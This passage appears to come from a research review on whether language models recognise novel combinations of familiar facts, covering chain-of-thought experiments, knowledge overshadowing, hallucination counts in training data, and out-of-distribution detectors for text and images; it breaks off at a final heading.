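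The result changed when only the first fact was invented. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B which programming language a fictional person likes best, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Averaged over 17 such sets of facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-step questions. The researchers do not explain the difference. The work of Zhang and colleagues suggests one reason, which is that many of the real facts had probably already appeared as second steps in the original training text. The models also beat chance when both facts were invented but appeared together in the same training document or in the prompt.

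### What writing out the steps changes

The models in these tests had to answer immediately. If a model first writes out an intermediate step, such as "Anna's mother is Ruth" (chain-of-thought reasoning), the second step becomes an ordinary question about Ruth, of a kind it has already learned to answer. The models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned answered most of the two-step questions about fictional couples correctly this way. Pruthi and colleagues trained "step-by-step" models to write the result of each function before applying the next. These models were nearly perfect on the letter substitutions, where the direct models had scored zero. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) adds that worked examples in the prompt can help a transformer connect separately learned facts by showing it the right order.

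Writing out steps does not make every new combination easy. The step-by-step models became less accurate as the coverage shift grew, that is, as functions appeared more often in positions where they had rarely appeared in training. They also did well only on sequences about as long as those in training. When many sequences were equivalent, some models took shortcuts and gave the right final output after wrong intermediate ones.

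Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) draw a more pessimistic conclusion in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained models from scratch on two operations: replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and moving the first letter to the end. Applying two operations in a row, with repeats allowed, gives four possible sequences. When the researchers trained models on three of these sequences and tested them on the fourth, the share of fully correct responses fell from 100% to 0.01%.

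The written steps help to explain the failure. When training covered every order except replacing the letters twice, Zhao and colleagues found that models got the intermediate step right in 100% of cases but the answer right in only 0.01%. For "APPLE", the correct steps are "NCCYR" and then "APPLE" again. They attribute the errors to models following the most similar sequence from training, which would lead from "NCCYR" to "CCYRN". A model trained only on replacing and then moving, and tested on the reverse order, always gave the right answer but never the right intermediate step. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the new sequence was equivalent to the old one in the sense of Pruthi and colleagues.

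Differences in training coverage probably explain part of why writing out steps worked so well in one set of experiments and so badly in the other. In the test on replacing the letters twice, replacement fills each place in one third of the training sequences and in all of the test sequences. This makes the position-wise shift log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, whereas the random splits of Pruthi and colleagues keep it small. Their models also learned from many sequences of six functions. Training on only three sequences of two operations does little to make a model learn a general rule. So "mirage" is too strong a word for step-by-step reasoning in general. The failure was also easy to fix, since a model quickly learned the missing combination when that combination made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B showed similar trends to the small models.

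### Verified answers and imitated reasoning

A model may get a two-step question wrong only because it doesn't reliably know one of the facts. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) try to rule this out. They asked released models about the order of historical events, such as whether penicillin was discovered before the First World War ended. Their "double gate" keeps a question only if the model dates every event correctly under several wordings and also answers each sub-question correctly on its own. They then measured the share of the remaining questions that the model still got wrong. They did not control the models' original training data, so we can only presume that the combinations were new.

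Three of the models knew the single facts about equally well (88% to 90%), but their failure rates on questions about two events were 0%, 12% and 47%. Qwen3-8B, which had no failures, had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs whose final answers are correct. DeepHermes-3, which failed most often, had learned to imitate written reasoning from another model. These rates are based on only 17 to 25 questions per model. On a larger set of 360 short questions, DeepHermes-3 failed 16% of the time and Qwen3-8B never did. On a mixed set that included scientific facts, DeepHermes-3 failed 24% of the time and Qwen3-8B 21%. The models also differ in many ways besides this part of their training, so the 47-point gap does not reliably show the effect of the training method.

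For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained copies of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three ways on the same two-event and four-event questions. Before training, the model failed on 69.8% of the four-event questions that passed both gates. The failure rate was 63.8% after training on correct answers alone, 76.9% after training on worked solutions, and 24.5% after reinforcement learning, which hardly changed the model's knowledge of the single facts.

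That last figure may not show how well the model handles new combinations, because some of the test questions may have been used in training. The model trained on 120 questions, and the benchmark contains exactly 120 questions about two and four events. The longer questions are better evidence because the researchers kept them out of training. Reinforcement learning reduced failures from 78.9% to 59.5% on questions about six events, but only from 81.1% to 74.2% on those about eight.

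Letting a model reason more also helped. With its "thinking" mode on, Qwen3-8B corrected 23 of 32 earlier failures on questions about four or more events. Yu and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from how much computation a model does while answering. They also argue that looking up the facts isn't the main obstacle, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept failing when the prompt supplied them. Their figures for that test conflict, though. They report that the model got 97% of one set of 33 questions right, which leaves one mistake, but also that it made 11 mistakes on the 12 questions that passed the gate.

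### Whether confidence fell

Pruthi, Karmim, Zhang, Zhao and their colleagues scored models by whether their outputs were correct, or how close they came. They did not measure whether confidence fell along with accuracy. Karmim and colleagues, for instance, had the model write its most probable token at each step, so it gives the same wrong birthday whether it assigns that answer a probability of 0.9 or 0.2. The experiments in which the combinations are certain to be new therefore do not show whether the models detected that they were new.

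Balesni and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that answer. Throughout training, it was almost the same as the loss on answers taken at random from other test questions, so the models gave the right city about as much probability as a random one.

This does not show whether the models were uncertain. Suppose a question has 100 possible cities as answers. One model gives each city a probability of 1%, while another gives 90% to an arbitrary city and splits the other 10% among the rest. Averaged over many such questions, both models give the correct city no more probability than a random one, but only the first model's low confidence would warn that its answer is unreliable. Distinguishing the two would require measuring entropy, which is high when probability is spread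 over many answers and low when it is concentrated on a few. It is about 6.6 bits for the first model and 1.1 bits for the second.

Yu and colleagues recorded abstention. Their prompts allowed a model to reply that the evidence was insufficient if it was genuinely uncertain. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 122 questions whose individual facts it knew, using three versions of the prompt. The last column below follows from their figures:

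| What the prompt asked for | Abstained | Correct, out of all questions | Correct, out of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief reasoning, then an answer | 3.3% | 26.2% | 27% |
| An answer only | 25.4% | 19.7% | 26% |
| An answer in plain text | 45.9% | 15.6% | 29% |

With the first prompt, the model answered about 70% of the questions wrongly and abstained on almost none. The other prompts made it abstain far more often, but its remaining answers were hardly more accurate. If it had abstained mainly where it was about to fail, accuracy on the answered questions (the last column) should have risen clearly. The first prompt is not fully comparable with the other two because only it included reasoning, which can itself improve answers. Between the other two, abstention nearly doubled while accuracy on the answered questions rose by only two or three points, which could easily be chance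 with so few questions.

The same models all abstained when Yu and colleagues asked about invented people and objects without supplying any facts about them. When the models failed on combinations of known facts, they usually gave wrong answers. The researchers sorted 251 failures from their shorter tests and set aside 70 that came from formatting or scoring. Only 27 of the remaining 181 were abstentions. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that models treat an unknown name differently from a combination they can't handle. However, the models had about seven or eight billion parameters, and the combinations may not have been new.

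*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models sometimes fail to notice that a question is a combination at all. The researchers tested 12 models on simple operations, such as replacing words with their opposites or swapping their order, each represented by a symbol. The prompt itself assigned the symbols their meanings, so the models could hardly have learned the combinations in training. When a query combined two operations, the models often carried out just one, and more examples of the simple tasks usually made this worse. In Mistral-7B, attention patterns, which reflect how strongly a model draws on each part of the text, were about as similar between simple and combined queries as within either group. The patterns differed more for another combined task, on which accuracy was high. The researchers did not measure confidence, and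 a model could still contain signs of the combination outside its attention patterns.

### How far small models speak for large ones

The small models in these experiments were trained only on artificial data, whereas large models are trained on many texts that connect facts in many different ways. If Zhang and colleagues are right that a model can use a fact as a second step only if the fact served as one in training, large models should have few problems with well-known facts and many more with rarely mentioned ones. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether ordinary text, in which related facts often occur close together, could replace the combined statements they had to add. Balesni and colleagues warn that an artificial experiment can miss an ability that a model has, and that success on real questions may come from documents that already state the answer.

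Reinforcement learning experiments on larger models offer a partial check. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematical problems so that each needs the result of the one before. Training on pairs of problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% in a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion. Training only on the separate skills works less well. *OMEGA* (2025) considerably improved individual mathematical skills, but in almost all cases models that had mastered two skills failed on problems requiring both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practising component tasks did not by itself teach models to combine them.

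Studies disagree about how much practice with combinations a model needs. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but had no effect if the model had never seen a combined example. The paper notes that this conflicts with another study, in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models learned through reinforcement learning to reach a target number by arithmetic on a given set of numbers. They generalized to forms of calculation that had not occurred in this training, although some forms remained difficult. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B on short texts that each displayed up to three writing skills.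 Both models became better at combining four or five skills that the fine-tuning texts had not used.

These results make it unlikely that the near-zero scores of small direct models reflect a general limit. But in the experiments on larger models, researchers controlled only the last stage of training, so a combination that was new at that stage may have appeared in earlier training data. To be certain that a combination is new, researchers have so far had to use small models or invented facts.

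Besides size, another obstacle to applying these findings to the question about ceftriaxone and lansoprazole is that nearly all of these experiments withhold combinations that can be derived, so the best response is to work out the answer. If a model were trained on arbitrary facts about pairs, with some pairs left out, it could not work out the missing facts. Its confidence on those pairs would show more directly whether it can tell that it never learned them.

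## Wrong answers compared with counts in the training text

Researchers can sometimes search a model's training data even when they did not choose it. The Allen Institute for AI releases the full training text of its OLMo language models. The first OLMo's training text, called Dolma, has about 3 trillion tokens, and OLMo-2's has about 4 trillion. An index called Infini-gram lets researchers count a phrase in collections this large within milliseconds. They count the passages that mention each concept in a question and those that mention both, then check whether the model is wrong more often when few passages mention both.

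Rare concepts seldom share a passage even by chance, so the joint count needs a comparison. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) uses pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

Suppose that, out of 10 million passages, 2,000 mention lansoprazole and 5,000 mention ceftriaxone. If the mentions were independent, the expected number of passages containing both would be one. Ten such passages would be ten times the expected number. Finding none would be only weak evidence against independence, because independent mentions would produce that result about 37% of the time.

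A zero count also doesn't prove that a combination is new, since a search for exact words misses synonyms and brand names. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) looked up key phrases from three collections of questions in a training corpus. Between 39% and 55% of the phrases never occurred, including "macos operating system", even though the concept is familiar. Conversely, a hospital's price list may mention both drugs without any information about taking them together. Even a strong correlation between low counts and errors would not show that the missing pair caused the errors, because concepts that rarely occur together are often rare individually too.

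*HALoGEN* (2025) took 100 false claims about pairs of people from each of three models and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document. This fits the idea that models invent links between people whom the training text never connects. But there was no matching count for true claims, so we can't tell whether low counts are specific to errors or typical of pairs of people in general. Other errors can be traced to the training text, where about 72% of the nonexistent software packages named by one model did occur.

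### Knowledge overshadowing

Some wrong answers would be right if the question had one condition fewer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing. For a question with conditions *A* and *B*, they say that *A* overshadows *B* when

*p*(*y* | *A*, *B*) ≈ *p*(*y* | *A*)

where *y* is the model's answer. In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, report that a Qwen model, asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The invented probabilities below show what may have happened:

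| Answer | Question without "African" | With "African", overshadowed | With "African", used properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| An African researcher | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| All other names | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

In the overshadowed case, the model in effect answers an easier question about famous researchers in general. It has learned a good answer to that question, so the reply is fluent. The top probability is about as high as it would be for the easier question, so it doesn't indicate an error.

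To see whether such errors follow the training data, the 2024 study put a few prompts to OLMo-7B and counted mentions in Dolma:

| The prompt asked for | Errors in the answer | Mentions of the common counterpart | Mentions of what the prompt asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female AI scientists | Two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio | 431 | 0 |
| Black scientists | Two white men, an Asian man and an actress | 120,650 | 15,204 |
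| Famous homosexual marriages | A heterosexual couple | 15,446 | 4,045 |
| Someone who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity | Albert Einstein | 11,365 | 7,265 |

Only the first row has a count of zero for the requested combination. Even there, the model's answer began with Fei-Fei Li, who is a female AI scientist, so the model had learned something relevant that the count missed. In the other rows the combination occurs thousands of times, so overshadowing can also affect combinations that are present in the training text but have more common alternatives. These few prompts were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how often overshadowing happens.

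### The "law" and its fit

Controlled training gives stronger evidence. The researchers built pairs of facts that share most of their words but have different answers, and trained the model on more examples of one fact than the other, in a fixed ratio. They then measured how often the model gave the common fact's answer to the question about the rarer fact, and divided this by how often it gave that answer to the question about the common fact, where it was correct. If those figures are 45% and 90%, the relative hallucination rate *R* is 50%. For questions about the dates of invented events, *R* for Llama-2-7B rose from 46% with ten common examples per rare one to 71% with a hundred.

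*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* relates *R* to three variables:

- *P* = *m*/*n*, the relative popularity of the common fact.
- *L*, the length of the shared words plus the distinguishing words, divided by the length of the distinguishing words. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", six words are shared and only "singer" distinguishes the question, so *L* = (6 + 1)/1 = 7.
- *S*, the number of parameters in the model.

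When the researchers trained models on random sequences of tokens and varied one factor at a time, *R* rose in proportion to the logarithm of each:

*R*(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P*c), *R*(*L*) = β log(*L*/*L*c), *R*(*S*) = γ log(*S*/*S*c)

The Greek letters and the values marked c are constants fitted to the data. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 should add as much to the rate as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The fitted lines also predicted the rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8.0%. For a true rate of 50%, an error of that size would be a prediction of 46% or 54%.

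"Law" is too strong a word for this. The three formulas are separate fits, and they can't hold indefinitely because a logarithm keeps growing while the rate levels off. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had reached 100% on the earlier study's synthetic data at a ratio of 100:1. The finding that larger models do worse comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters. The researchers also concede that they can't measure *P* precisely in real text. For a completely new combination, *n* is zero and *P* = *m*/*n* is undefined, so the law can't be used to make a prediction.

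### Removing one condition at a time

The definition suggests a test that needs no access to the training text. It involves deleting one word from the question and measuring how much the probabilities of the next token change. If they barely change when "African" is deleted, the model probably wasn't using that word. Zhang and colleagues do this for each token and give less weight to a deletion if some plausible answers depend on the deleted word.

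If deleting a condition from a question does not change the model's answer, the test cannot by itself show whether the model wrongly ignored the condition or the condition was irrelevant. For example, deleting "in Leeds" from a question about how lansoprazole works should not change the answer.

The 2024 study reports F1 scores of up to 82% for predicting errors. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. On questions about celebrities, the detector scored 74% for Llama-2-7B, but the model answered 82.7% of them wrongly. If the detector faced the same questions, flagging every answer would have scored 2 × 0.827/(1 + 0.827), or about 91%. The detector did better than flagging everything where errors were rarer. Phi-2 got 23.1% of one set of questions about dates wrong, so flagging every answer would score about 38%, while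 the detector scored 59%.

In the 2025 version, the researchers asked Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7B whether they were confident in the answer they were about to give. The models' replies predicted their errors with an accuracy of only 0% to 5%, depending on the task, compared with 18% to 43% for removing words on the same tasks. Both models are old and the word-removal detector still did poorly, but the models' stated confidence clearly gave little warning of these errors.

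Once the overshadowed word is known, the same comparison can correct the answer. The method divides each answer's probability when the question includes the word by its probability when the word is left out, then picks the answer with the highest ratio. In the invented example, Bengio gets 0.38/0.40 = 0.95 and the African researcher gets 0.03/0.01 = 3, so the method picks the African researcher. On a test that asks for a proverb with an unusual last word, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat from 28.8% to 41.9%. On synthetic facts, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%. In both tests, the right answer was in the training data or the prompt. If a pair of drugs is absent from training and the answer depends on a fact specific to that pair, the model has no suppressed answer to recover, and dividing one small probability by another could favor an arbitrary answer.

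### When a strong association hides a gap

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a more general account of why some errors are confident. They measure how strongly a fragment of the input, *s*, raises the probability of an output, *o*:

Ψ(*o*, *s*) = log [*P*(*o* | *s*) / *P*(*o*)]

If the fragments act independently, their effects add up, and the model answers wrongly when the total for a wrong answer exceeds the total for the right one. For example, OLMo-7B was asked to continue a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". It wrote "Elton John", who is English. Adding "He never watched the Lion King" made that answer more likely, although the sentence is no evidence for it. Elton John wrote songs for the film, and the model had learned to associate him with it from its training text, Dolma.

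According to Sun and colleagues, a model is overconfident when the association with a wrong answer is much stronger than the association with the right one. When all associations are close to zero, as with very rare facts or unusual inputs, its output is nearly random. If this is right, the novelty of a combination does not determine the model's confidence. When asked about two drugs, a model could confidently give a wrong answer because one of the drugs is strongly associated with it, an error researchers call an associated hallucination. If neither drug has a strong association with any answer, the model could make an uncertain guess.

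### Fame or specific associations

Two studies seem to disagree about which associations lead models to wrong answers. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. Roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right one, and 20% to 40% appeared in more Wikipedia articles alongside the entity in the question than the right answer did. For example, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director.

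*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found no such preference for famous names. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar candidates, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. They made this mistake less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For Claude with little reasoning, the error rate was 17.4% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34.2% otherwise.

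Missing knowledge explains only some of these errors. In the same setting, Claude answered separate questions about both candidates correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, Claude made 5 errors in 2,925 questions. Hu and colleagues blame associations between a person and a specific award, institution or field, which can outweigh the fact that decides the answer.

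The two results are compatible, mainly because the tasks differ. When an open question asks for a player's birthplace, a model that doesn't know it can guess a big city. Only 13% of ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were distinct, so it kept repeating the same ones. When a model chooses between two scientists, it has to rule one out, and fame may help because the model has learned more about a famous scientist.

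The evidence that models generally favour more famous wrong answers is also weaker than it looks. In Hu and colleagues' study, the wrong candidate was the more famous one in up to 57% of a model's errors, but this was also true of 61% of all the questions. Ni and colleagues give no such baseline for their figures of 40% to 70%. ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were much more popular than the right ones (a median of 186 language editions against 75), but its wrong film directors were less popular (5 against 21).

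Their count of shared articles is closer to what Hu and colleagues have in mind, but it includes any joint mention, whatever the relation. Neither study counted occurrences in the models' own training text. Relation-specific associations are therefore a plausible explanation for the scientist errors, but that explanation is still an inference.

### How many combinations are missing

Large datasets leave out many ordinary combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tabulated which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. Most cells of the table were empty. Some of the missing pairs are nonsense, such as "liquid seat", but plausible ones like "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were also rare or absent.

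A rough calculation shows that even a very large dataset can have few or no examples of some combinations. According to *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025), a typical colour appears in 2.16% of LAION-400M captions and a typical object in 1.63%, so by chance alone the two would appear together in about 141,000 captions. A typical concept in the rarest group appears in only 0.0003%, or 1,200 captions. By chance, it would appear with a typical object in about 20 captions, and with both a typical object and a typical colour in fewer than one.

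Real counts fall in a similar way. *SuperCLIP* (2025) searched 10 million captions from another collection, DataComp-1B, for eight simple pairs such as a man and a tie. Each pair matched between 32 and 1,300 captions, but adding one detail, such as the man *fixing* his tie, cut the counts to between 0 and 59. Captions are short and leave out much of what a picture shows, so these gaps are probably larger than those in a text corpus of trillions of tokens. But the same multiplication applies to text, where a question about two drugs, a disease and an age group joins four concepts.

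### Confidence on pairs known to be absent

Some evidence suggests that a model's confidence varies with how often two things occur together. Ni and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of an answer's tokens. After they controlled for the popularity of the question's entity and of the answer, ChatGPT's confidence in its wrong answers still rose with the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both, with a correlation of 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. The correlation was weaker for the other five models (0.14 to 0.46) and roughly zero for birthplaces. Confidence was nonetheless far too high, averaging 0.765 on wrong answers across models and datasets. Adjusting it with the popularity and co-occurrence counts reduced the average to 0.254, so the counts contained information that the models' confidence did not reflect.

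*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct test because it searches the real training text of OLMo-2. The system extracts the claims from each sentence the model writes and counts how often the two entities in a claim occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in that text. If the count is zero, it looks up the subject in Wikipedia and has the model rewrite the sentence. It also looks up the whole question at the start if the entities in it are rare. On one set of two-step questions, OLMo-2-13B answered 28.5% correctly without lookup and 41.7% with this system. The best rival method, which uses the model's own uncertainty to decide when to look something up, reached 29.7%. In one example, a rival method measured low uncertainty on the name of the wrong director and high uncertainty on "II", which the model had copied from the question.

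This suggests that a zero count often identifies errors that the model's uncertainty misses. But Min and colleagues compare complete systems, which also differ in what they search for. They score the final answers and do not report how confident OLMo-2 was when the count was zero. They also count pairings of an entity with the model's *answer*, whereas a new combination pairs concepts within the question.

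No published study appears to have tested whether a model is less confident on questions that combine concepts confirmed never to occur together in its training text than on questions that combine equally common concepts that do. Without that comparison, counts can show that models make confident errors about rare or missing pairs, but not whether a pair's absence lowers their confidence.

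## Detectors for unusual inputs, tested on recombined parts

Most users of a language model can't search its training text, so any warning about a new combination has to come from the question, the model's calculations or its replies. Out-of-distribution detectors compute a score from one of these and flag inputs whose score passes a threshold. Researchers usually test these detectors on inputs from a different source or about a different topic. New combinations of familiar parts are harder to detect, and they affect the common scores in different ways.

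### What the common scores measure

The simplest score is the probability that a classifier gives to its most likely category. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that this probability tends to be lower for errors and out-of-distribution inputs than for correct answers. The counterpart in a language model is the probability of the most likely token.

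Suppose a classifier learns to tell squares from circles, but only from red squares and blue circles. It adds up evidence *e* for "square" and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−*e*)). If red and square each count +2, and blue and circle each count −2, a red square gets 0.98 and a red circle gets 0.5, a clear warning. But colour alone separates the training images, so the classifier might ignore shape and count red as +4. It would then call a red circle a square with a probability of 0.98. If it ignored colour instead, it would be equally confident, but correct. A new combination lowers the classifier's confidence only when the cues it has learned conflict.

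In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more generally that such scores measure doubt about which label to choose, not whether an input is new. They tested a BART language model that classifies how two sentences are related. At a threshold that accepted 95% of examples from the familiar dataset, the detectors also accepted more than 95% of examples from a second dataset and more than 92% from a third. Random scoring would have accepted 95% of each.

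Other detectors measure distance from the training examples. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, average the hidden states of all tokens in a text to get one vector, *z*. From many training texts, they compute the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the vector's components vary together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance:

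*MD*(*z*) = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

The covariance makes this score sensitive to pairings. Suppose red and square are coded as +1, and blue and circle as −1, with random variation of variance 0.1 around each value. After training on equal numbers of red squares and blue circles, a red square scores 0.95 and a red circle scores 20. The gap is large because colour and shape were almost perfectly correlated in training. Without any correlation, both would score 1.8. In a large medical corpus, where each drug appears alongside many others, one missing pair would hardly change the covariance.

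A third approach uses the likelihood of the text, usually expressed as perplexity. For *N* tokens *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the perplexity is

exp[−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *P*(*u*ᵢ | *u*₁, …, *u*ᵢ₋₁)]

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity as a stand-in for how far a statement lies from the training data. Perplexity should rise when a question pairs two drugs in a new way, because the probability of "ceftriaxone" depends on whether "lansoprazole" came before it. But perplexity is averaged over the whole text, which makes the effect small. If the new pairing makes the second name ten times less likely in a question of 20 tokens, perplexity rises by only 12%, and an unusual turn of phrase could easily raise it as much.

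Ren and colleagues compared the two approaches on a model trained to summarize BBC news. The perplexity of its summaries had an AUROC of only 0.42 for detecting articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and 0.91 for stories from Reddit. A relative version of the distance, which subtracts the distance to general web text, reached 0.96 and 1.00 on the same two sources. In a similar test on translation, no detector scored above 0.51 on legal sentences. The legal set shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set, and it also shared many longer word sequences. The result therefore doesn't test recombination alone, but it suggests that familiar wording can make a change of source hard to detect.

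Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to the same question and group those that imply each other. If group *k* contains a share *p*ₖ of the answers, the simplest version of the score, as *HalluScan* (2026) gives it, is

*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

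Suppose six of ten answers say that lansoprazole and ceftriaxone do not interact, three say that together they affect the heart, and one says that lansoprazole weakens the antibiotic. The semantic entropy is then 1.3 bits. It would be zero if all ten agreed, even in different words. In tests on models that are now old, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy that treats every wording as a different answer.

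Semantic entropy rises on a new combination only if the model's answers vary. It is correctly zero when a model converts half a grain correctly ten times, but it is also zero when a model replies "no interaction" ten times only because most drugs don't interact. *Semantic Energy* (2025) notes that language models readily repeat the same wrong answer, and Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. Some failures on withheld combinations may be systematic. The small models of Zhao and colleagues, for example, seemed to follow whichever training sequence was most similar. According to *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), entropy also can't separate an honest "I don't know" from a confident correct answer in models trained to decline, because they produce the refusal with low entropy too.

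### Image detectors that check how parts fit together

Researchers have tested detectors on recombined parts more directly with images than with text. The image results may not carry over to language, where it is less obvious what the parts are and how they should fit together.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoOD, a method that scores the parts of an object separately from their arrangement. CoOD uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text. A language model first lists the parts of each familiar category, such as a basket's body and handle. CoOD finds these parts in the image and checks how well each matches its description. To score the arrangement, it pairs patches of the image with patches of a stored normal image. It then shifts, rotates and stretches one layout to fit the other, and measures how far apart the paired patches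 remain. A cup with its handle on the inside might have normal parts but would fit badly. The final score is a weighted sum of the parts score and the arrangement score.

The researchers built two test sets of unusual arrangements. For one, they had an image generator draw objects with a part in an impossible position. For the other, they regrouped categories from the image collection ImageNet so that familiar and new categories had similar parts in different arrangements. The table gives AUROCs:

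| Detector | Impossible objects | Regrouped ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image comparison with category names (MCM) | 0.545 | 0.688 |
| Best rival on each test | 0.763 | 0.700 |
| CoOD, fast version without the arrangement score | 0.811 | 0.646 |
| Full CoOD | 0.942 | 0.754 |

Checking the arrangement explains only some of the gain on the impossible objects, because the fast version skips that check and still achieves two thirds of the improvement over MCM. The gain on the ImageNet categories is modest. With a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, full CoOD still accepts about 67% of the images from the new categories. The arrangements are new relative to the chosen familiar categories, but CLIP learned from a huge collection of captioned images, so we can only presume that they were new to CLIP.

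*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) presents a method called OCO, which divides an image into six parts, assigns each part to a known category and stores every mixture of categories it finds in the training images. It then sorts new images into those with a single category, those with a stored mixture and those with an unrecorded mixture, and uses a different formula for each group. OCO found stored mixtures in 54.9% of the normal test images and unrecorded mixtures in 67.9% of the images from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs very different from the training images.

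OCO's average AUROC was 0.860 with one underlying image model and 0.878 with another, compared with 0.839 and 0.870 for the best competing methods. But the unusual images in these tests show unfamiliar categories, not new mixtures of familiar ones. OCO has to assign a penguin to categories it knows, so it may label some parts of the picture as a camel and others as a seabird. An unfamiliar object can therefore produce a mixture that OCO has no record of. The record also includes proportions, so two dog parts and one cat part count as a different mixture from one dog part and two cat parts.

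Factory inspection comes closer to the problem of new combinations. A logical anomaly is a product in which every part present looks normal, but parts are missing, surplus or wrongly combined. The standard benchmark, MVTec LOCO, covers five kinds of product. *Component-aware anomaly detection framework for adjustable and logical industrial visual inspection* (2023) reports that it contains 1,772 normal training images and 561 test images with logical anomalies. One of the products is bottled juice, and *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) explains that the cherry, orange and banana juices each carry a matching fruit icon. Orange juice with a cherry icon is like the red circle in the earlier example, because a detector that learns colours and icons separately would not flag it. Efe and Temizel therefore automatically sort the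 normal images into groups that separate the three juices.

Early detectors did badly on logical anomalies. *Set Features for Anomaly Detection* (2023) found that rival methods performed close to chance on bags of screws. Two recent methods, CSAD and SALAD, reach average AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.964 on the benchmark's logical anomalies. When Efe and Temizel darkened some of the test images and zoomed out on others, without changing the products shown, their AUROCs fell to 0.681 and 0.623. CSAD and SALAD rely partly on the distance between an image and normal images, and darkening a photograph of a correct bottle also increases that distance. A detector of unusual text might react similarly to a change of wording.

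Efe and Temizel instead trained a classifier on normal images and on edited copies that each broke one rule. It scored 0.932 on the original test images and 0.925 on the altered set, although its training included no darkening or zooming out. Showing a detector examples of wrong combinations can therefore teach it to ignore irrelevant changes in appearance. The approach requires someone to describe a correct product, which is feasible for a factory, where any departure from the description is a fault. For language, it suits invalid combinations better than unstudied pairs of drugs, where no rule determines the right answer.

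### Parsers, noun compounds and program code

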